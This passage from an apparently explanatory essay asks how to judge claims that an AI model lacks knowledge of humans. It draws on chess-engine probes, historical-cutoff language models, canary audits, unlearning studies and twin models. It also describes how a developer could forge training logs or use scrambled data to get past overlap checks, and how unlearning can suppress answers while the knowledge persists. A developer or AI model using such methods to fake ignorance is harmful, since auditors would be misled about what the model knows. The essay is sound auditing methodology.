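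These concepts are human only in the sense that people named them. Whether a player has both bishops depends on the board, and a queen is worth more than a pawn because of how the pieces move. A non-human mind that took up chess would need the same ideas. The probes also can't establish that the network uses a concept, because they detect correlation, and the network may hold a different quantity that correlates with the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this, and found a few concepts that they couldn't predict at all.

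AlphaZero's opening moves separate what the rules of chess determine from what they leave open. In the recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the variety of first moves, measured in bits, was 0.33. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play. AlphaZero's variety fell instead. It started at 4.32 bits (log₂ 20), with all 20 legal moves equally likely, and dropped to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits.

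Black's reply to the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, is an even clearer example. Human players long thought the Berlin defence slightly worse than the traditional pawn move, and took it up widely only after Vladimir Kramnik, a world champion, had used it at the highest level. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high. The two moves are about equally good in theory, so chance determined which one got the higher probability in each run. AlphaZero could not have worked out from the rules which move people had preferred, or for how long.

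A network can derive knowledge that people lack without learning anything about people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that appeared in its own games but not in human ones. They taught some of these to four leading grandmasters by showing them example positions, and all four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most human players would capture on the king's side, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. AlphaZero had worked out that the retreat was better, but it had no way to work out that most people would miss it. Karvonen's network, which was much weaker at chess but had trained on human games, could tell strong players from weak ones.

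### Models that stop at 1930 or 1900

Experiments with historical language models test whether a model can get from one body of human knowledge to a later one, which is a slightly different question. Levine and colleagues gave talkie, their model trained on text from before 1931, a standard set of Python problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than matching models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were all either simple one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example.

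The prompt for talkie's best answer contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by copying the first and changing a plus sign to a minus. The prompt supplied Python's notation, which people could have designed differently. It is a necessary truth that subtraction undoes addition, and talkie could apply it without having read about computers.

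Events are harder to derive than programs. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal, in bits per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This pattern is expected if the later events were contingent and the model had no evidence of them except the little that leaked through its filter.

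*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise in other models, comparing text from before and after each model's own cutoff:

| Model | Cutoff | Surprise before (bits per byte) | Surprise after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 19% |

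TimeCapsuleLLM predicts later text worse than talkie does. Its rise in the last row is small mainly because it also predicts earlier text poorly.

A rise in surprise doesn't prove ignorance, either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese trained on text from before 1840, and tests it and several others on historical annals. Because some passages are harder to predict than others, the researchers divided each model's surprise by that of a modern model. This relative surprise rose by about 9% after 1840 even in a model whose training collection contained the annals. Later text may be harder to predict for models trained mostly on older text, whether or not it was in their training data, so part of talkie's rise could have the same cause.

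Physics is a better subject for testing derivation, because new laws might follow from old observations. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla has tried something similar with GPT-1900, a family of models with 3.29 billion weights trained on old text. According to the page for one of them, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla first trained the model further on physics texts. Hla then gave it descriptions of observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and rewarded it for reasoning about why the old physics failed. Its score on Hla's physics evaluation reached 0.58, and a later version scored higher.

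The model had more than first principles to work from. The observations were evidence, and someone who knew the later physics had chosen them from everything that puzzled physicists in 1900. The rewards gave the model more information by favouring some lines of reasoning over others. The training text may also have included writing from after 1900. The page for a sister model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, warns that the standard GPT-1900 base model "includes some post-1900 data". Hla made the sister model from a cleaner base, as a step towards repeating the work without that problem.

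Even a little later text in the training data matters, because recognising a discovery is much easier than making one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of a modern language model with 20 billion weights on five episodes, three from the history of science and two invented. The model had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. With the real names in place, it was right in 87% of 60 trials. With every name disguised, it was right in 48%, no better than guessing. The exception was Einstein's special relativity, where it scored 100% either way because the formula was recognisable from its algebra alone. If GPT-1900's training text included a few pages of later physics, its successes could also come from recognition.

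The failures of these models are little evidence of what a stronger reasoner could do. talkie and GPT-1900 are small, while the leading companies' models have become outstanding at mathematics.

The leading models have learned from an enormous amount of human text, so we can explain what they know about people without supposing they derived it from axioms. Systems that start only from axioms, such as the one Poesia and colleagues built, are far weaker at mathematics. Even if such a system became much better at it, its proofs would be equally valid whatever kinds of minds existed, and it would still have no evidence about who would read them.

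## What should be believed when the training record and the tests disagree?

Suppose a developer trains a theorem prover on formal proofs after filtering out every comment that mentions people, and then finds the prover can give the number of days in February. The training record supports the claim of ignorance, but the test counts against it. The reverse can also happen, when a record lists thousands of documents about people but the finished model fails every question about them.

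### A clean record and a right answer

A right answer from a supposedly ignorant model has four likely explanations. Human material may have leaked into the training data, the model may have inferred the answer from permitted data, it may have guessed, or the question may have given the answer away. Testers can separate these by looking at what else the model gets right:

| Explanation | What else the model should get right | Observation that would confirm it |
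|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Arbitrary details that nothing else predicts | A search finds the source, and a model retrained without it no longer gives the answer |
| Inference | Other cases of the same regularity | The model gets exceptions wrong in the direction the regularity predicts |
| Lucky guess | Nothing in particular | Its score falls to chance on new questions |
| Information in the question | Other questions with the same hints | The answer changes when testers change the hints |

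Arbitrary details are the best sign of leakage. The lengths of the twelve months follow no simple rule, so a prover that gives all of them correctly has probably trained on a calendar. Saying that humans have ten fingers is much weaker evidence, because base-ten numerals suggest the same number. The model talkie could only have learned about New Deal laws from later text, whereas Marosi and Antal's chess networks could work out how to respond to check from a related rule.

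Exceptions to a rule help to separate leakage from inference. A model that had inferred leap years from the extra day in every fourth year would probably add one to 1900, which was not a leap year. A model trained on a leaked encyclopaedia would have learned that exception.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, give the exact strength of this evidence when someone has chosen the detail at random. Suppose a publisher draws a code from N equally likely alternatives and adds it to an article. Testers then rank all N codes by how probable the model finds them. If the model never trained on the article or anything derived from it, the chance that the true code is among the top k is at most

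k / N.

This holds however the model ranks the codes, because only k codes can fill the top k places and the true code was drawn independently of the model. With nine-digit codes, a model that had not been exposed to the true code would rank it in the top thousand at most one time in a million.

The formula is only a rough guide for natural facts, such as the number of human fingers, because nobody drew them at random. For ordinary text, Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders can't work out how often a test would wrongly indicate that a developer trained on it. Outsiders would need to know how the model would have behaved without the text, which means retraining the model. Trying the test on articles published after training is a poor substitute, since those articles differ in topic and wording. People also quote and discuss articles, so a model can learn what an article reported without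 training on it.

Hints in a multiple-choice question can make a model seem to know things it doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues separated out 405 biology questions that other models had answered correctly from the options alone. Their two main filtered models scored 49% and 57% on those questions, but only about 34% on the rest. A tester who used only the guessable questions might have concluded that the filter had left a lot of biology in the training data.

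### When output misleads about input

A model can also reproduce a passage word for word even when a search of its training data does not find that passage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document and found 151,598 passages for which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

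The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. By a standard definition, none of these passages was in its training data, because the data contained no 50-token run from any of them. When Liu and colleagues applied a much stricter definition, deleting passages that shared even five consecutive tokens with the list, about 1% of the completions remained. But this removed about 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for exact matching.

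Many of the passages survived because they came from templates, such as a genealogy site's surname pages, which differ only in the name. Deleting one page leaves hundreds of near-copies. The researchers searched the data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found a near-duplicate of every one. After the strictest filtering, the remaining passages were mostly patterns that a model could continue without having memorised them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

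In this experiment, the model's output was misleading about which text it had trained on but a fairly good guide to what information the data contained. A developer who defines "nothing about humans" as "no document matches our list" can miss the same information in different wording, as the exact-match filter did.

The gap between the two definitions also makes cheating possible. Liu and colleagues took short texts too recent for existing models to have trained on and produced up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. In one method, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on the scrambled versions of one text, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could reproduce the original word for word. An overlap check would not have flagged the data.

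A dishonest developer could also falsify the training record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes efficient ways for a model's owner to forge a training log so that the model appears to have been trained without a chosen item. If a model gives a string of arbitrary facts about humans, a log that the developer produces afterwards is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on them. Logs that outsiders can spot-check, such as those in Liu and Sharma's system, should be harder to fake.

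The other misleading result comes from research on unlearning. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, used a standard collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They compared a model trained on all 200 with a control trained on 180. When they asked 400 direct questions about the other 20, the first model revealed the target information in 98.25% of its answers. The control did so in 23.75%, or 95 answers, although it had never been trained on those facts.

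Kim and colleagues attribute this to regularities that the 20 authors shared with the other 180. The control correctly answered that one author's books had not become films or series, and correctly suggested that a writer of "Love Inspired" books had also tried historical fiction. The language model that judged the answers may also have been too lenient. In one case the researchers count as a leak, the control said that an author drew inspiration from the rich history and diverse culture of Baku, which anyone might say about a novelist from an old city.

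A model that doesn't know the facts would therefore score roughly 23.75% on this test. Without the control, testers could not have known what score to expect, and a tester who expected zero would have wrongly concluded that such a model knew the facts.

### A record that includes human material

When the training record lists material about humans but the tests find no knowledge of them, the record should usually be believed over the tests. Training on a text is a direct cause of learning from it, while a model can fail a test for many reasons besides ignorance. A developer who wants to claim that the model lacks this knowledge also has little reason to list documents about humans that weren't used, so entries for such documents are more credible than a statement that there are none.

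The unlearning experiment also shows how a failed test can mislead. After Kim and colleagues applied an unlearning method called RMU to the fully trained model, the target information appeared in only 4% of its answers to direct questions. When they asked indirect questions, which described an author without giving the name, the information appeared in 14.55% of answers. This was close to the rate before unlearning (15.6%) and about four times the control's rate (3.6%).

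The RMU-treated model's score of 4% was suspicious because it was far below the control's 23.75%. A model that was never trained on a fact makes plausible guesses, some of which are right, but the RMU-treated model tended to give incoherent answers to direct questions. A score well below that of a model that lacks the knowledge is therefore a sign of suppression.

Asking a question only once can also miss knowledge. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that information seemingly removed from a model still appears when researchers sample many answers to the same question. To illustrate, if each answer had a 3% chance of revealing a fact, a hundred answers would have about a 95% chance of revealing it at least once.

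The training record should usually prevail, but not always, because models forget. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the researchers had planted certain texts in the data, such as invented biographies and passages from books. They chose at random how many copies of each text to plant, from none to 256. When they planted the texts only in the first quarter of training, a model with a billion weights showed no sign of having memorised them by the end. When they planted them only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Texts planted the same number of times were also memorised less strongly when the training data was larger.

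Wei and colleagues warn that their tests give only a lower limit on what a model has memorised. In one test, they gave a model a username from a planted conversation and asked it to choose that user's description from ten options. The model did little better than chance. When they instead gave it a description and asked it to choose the username from ten options, it was right up to 34% of the time.

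A failed test therefore deserves more weight if the training data included only a small amount of human material, all of it early in training. It deserves less weight for facts about people in ordinary text, which recur constantly throughout training.

### Combining the two

A developer can use the training record to estimate a starting probability that the model lacks the knowledge, then design tests to look for whatever the record could have missed. If the most likely leaks are comments in proof files, the testers should ask the model about things programmers mention in comments, such as names, dates and working hours.

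Suppose the developer of the prover examines the record and puts the probability that it has stored facts about humans at 10%. A test would find such facts 80% of the time if they were there, and would wrongly report them in 2% of ignorant models. If the prover fails the test, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 2%.

If the test finds facts, the probability rises to

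(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 82%.

All three of the developer's figures need evidence behind them. One way to get it is to plant marker facts, which researchers call *canaries*. The developer writes 1,000 comments about invented people, gives each person a randomly chosen date of birth, and mixes the comments into a copy of the raw data before filtering. The developer then counts the planted comments that are left, which doesn't require training a model. If 20 remain, the filter's miss rate is about 2%. If the filter also removed 490 real comments about people, it probably missed about ten others, since at that rate it would remove 490 out of 500.

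The planted comments have to resemble the real ones, or the miss rate will be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues faced this problem because nearly all their labelled examples were scientific papers, while biology on the web also appears in lectures, news articles and exam questions. They had a language model rewrite the papers in those forms, and used the rewritten versions to train and check their classifier.

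To estimate how often a test would catch a leak, the developer can train separate audit models on data that include some of the planted comments, then test whether those models have learned the dates. Choosing the dates at random also limits false alarms, as given by the k/N formula. But when the test finds no sign of a date, the audit model may never have learned it, so this method tends to underestimate how well the test detects knowledge that a model has.

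Whether a test detects a fact depends heavily on how many times the fact appears in training and when. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted secret codes in emails used to fine-tune a model with 1.7 billion weights. It measured *exposure*, which rises by one each time the true code's rank among the alternatives halves. With eight copies, the median exposure was 4, which puts the true code in about the top sixteenth. With 16 copies, the model could often recite the code exactly. Moving eight copies from the start of training to the end raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80, or from about the top 10% to the top 1%. A test that catches facts repeated 16 times may therefore miss one that leaked through a single early comment.

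According to *The Canary's Echo* (2025), models memorise strange-looking markers more readily but rarely produce them in ordinary output. Testers therefore have to ask about these markers directly or rank them against alternatives.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends planting realistic markers in the final model's training run, so that the audit measures the model people will use. That advice is for privacy audits and does not suit a claim of ignorance, because planted comments about invented people would teach the prover something about people. The paper's alternative, which is to train a second model with identical settings and plant the markers only in that one, works better here. Developers who reuse public data should also check it for other people's markers. The training mix released with *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) contains 60,000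 planted documents, some about fictional science, for experiments the researchers did not run for that paper.

### What a twin can and can't reveal

Comparing the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one shows whether the test works. If the unfiltered model, which trained on the human material, also fails, the filtered model's failure is no evidence of ignorance. For example, if a prover that outputs only Lean were mistakenly given an English test, its unfiltered counterpart would fail too. On the biology questions that were hard to guess, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only about nine percentage points higher than the filtered ones, which made it hard to distinguish a model that knew nothing from one that knew a little.

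A clean twin shows what score to expect from a model that lacks the knowledge, as the control did in the experiment with invented authors. For the prover, the twin could be a model of the same design trained only on proofs that a program generated from axioms.

Twins share their design, so they share some leaks. If both models use a list of tokens taken from English text, information in that list can raise both scores without showing up in the difference between them. Twins also require at least one extra training run, which is affordable for a small prover but may not be for a leading company's largest model.

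### When both kinds of evidence fail together

The calculation above assumes that the test is as good at finding what the filter missed as at finding human facts in general. That assumption is wrong if the developer builds both the filter and the test from one list of human-related terms. Suppose the list includes "finger" and "birthday" but not "fortnight" or "fathom", a unit of depth based on the span of a person's outstretched arms. The filter leaves "fortnight" and "fathom" in the data, and the test has no questions about them.

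The test might still find 80% of all human facts but only 10% of those that got past the filter. The relevant detection rate is 10%, since the filter has removed the other facts. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the knowledge would then fall from 10% to only about 9%, whereas the developer, using the 80% rate, would have reported 2%.

*Deep Ignorance* has this overlap. O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter terms from 15,231 papers in a collection that also included the source papers for the standard test questions, and they drew their own new questions from the same collection. This is reasonable for showing that filtering removes the kind of knowledge the test measures. To claim that the models knew no hazardous biology at all, they would need questions from people who had never used that collection.

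In unlearning research, an independent test can greatly change the result. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* examines models trained to forget certain topics using an existing dataset. The models appeared to have forgotten the topics on the dataset's own test, but a broader test from a different source found that they had kept much of that knowledge, and in some cases had forgotten none of it.

Even when a filter and a test don't share a list, they may both rest on the assumption that only text about humans can teach knowledge of humans. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter correctly approved. If they can, a model could have such an ability even if the filter's miss rate were zero. Tests of inference and readiness to learn are more likely to reveal this than another set of factual questions.

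### A claim that a developer could defend

A defensible claim has to specify the knowledge, the model, its access to tools, the evidence and the conditions that would void it. For the imaginary prover, with the figures used above, it might read:

> There is a probability of about 98% that Prover 3 stores no contingent facts about human bodies, lifespans or habits. This claim does not cover generic knowledge such as game theory, the ability to infer facts about humans from hints, or readiness to learn about humans. It applies only to the released weights, identified by their hash, when the prover runs without a network connection, a clock or access to other files and receives only program-generated formulas. The developer trained the prover from random weights on formal proofs, using single characters as tokens, and published a record of every file, setting and selection step. The filter removed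 490 comments about people and missed 2% of planted ones, so about ten real comments probably remain. The developer therefore put the probability of stored human facts at 10% before testing. People who had not seen the filter's word list or its sources wrote the test. It detected human facts in 80% of audit models trained on a similar number of planted comments, and wrongly reported them in 2% of models trained only on machine-generated proofs. It detected none in Prover 3, before or after fine-tuning on unrelated proofs. The claim is void if anyone trains the weights further, gives the prover human-written input or a search tool, discovers an influence on its training that the record omits, or finds a way to make it produce arbitrary facts about humans that the models trained on machine-generated proofs cannot produce.
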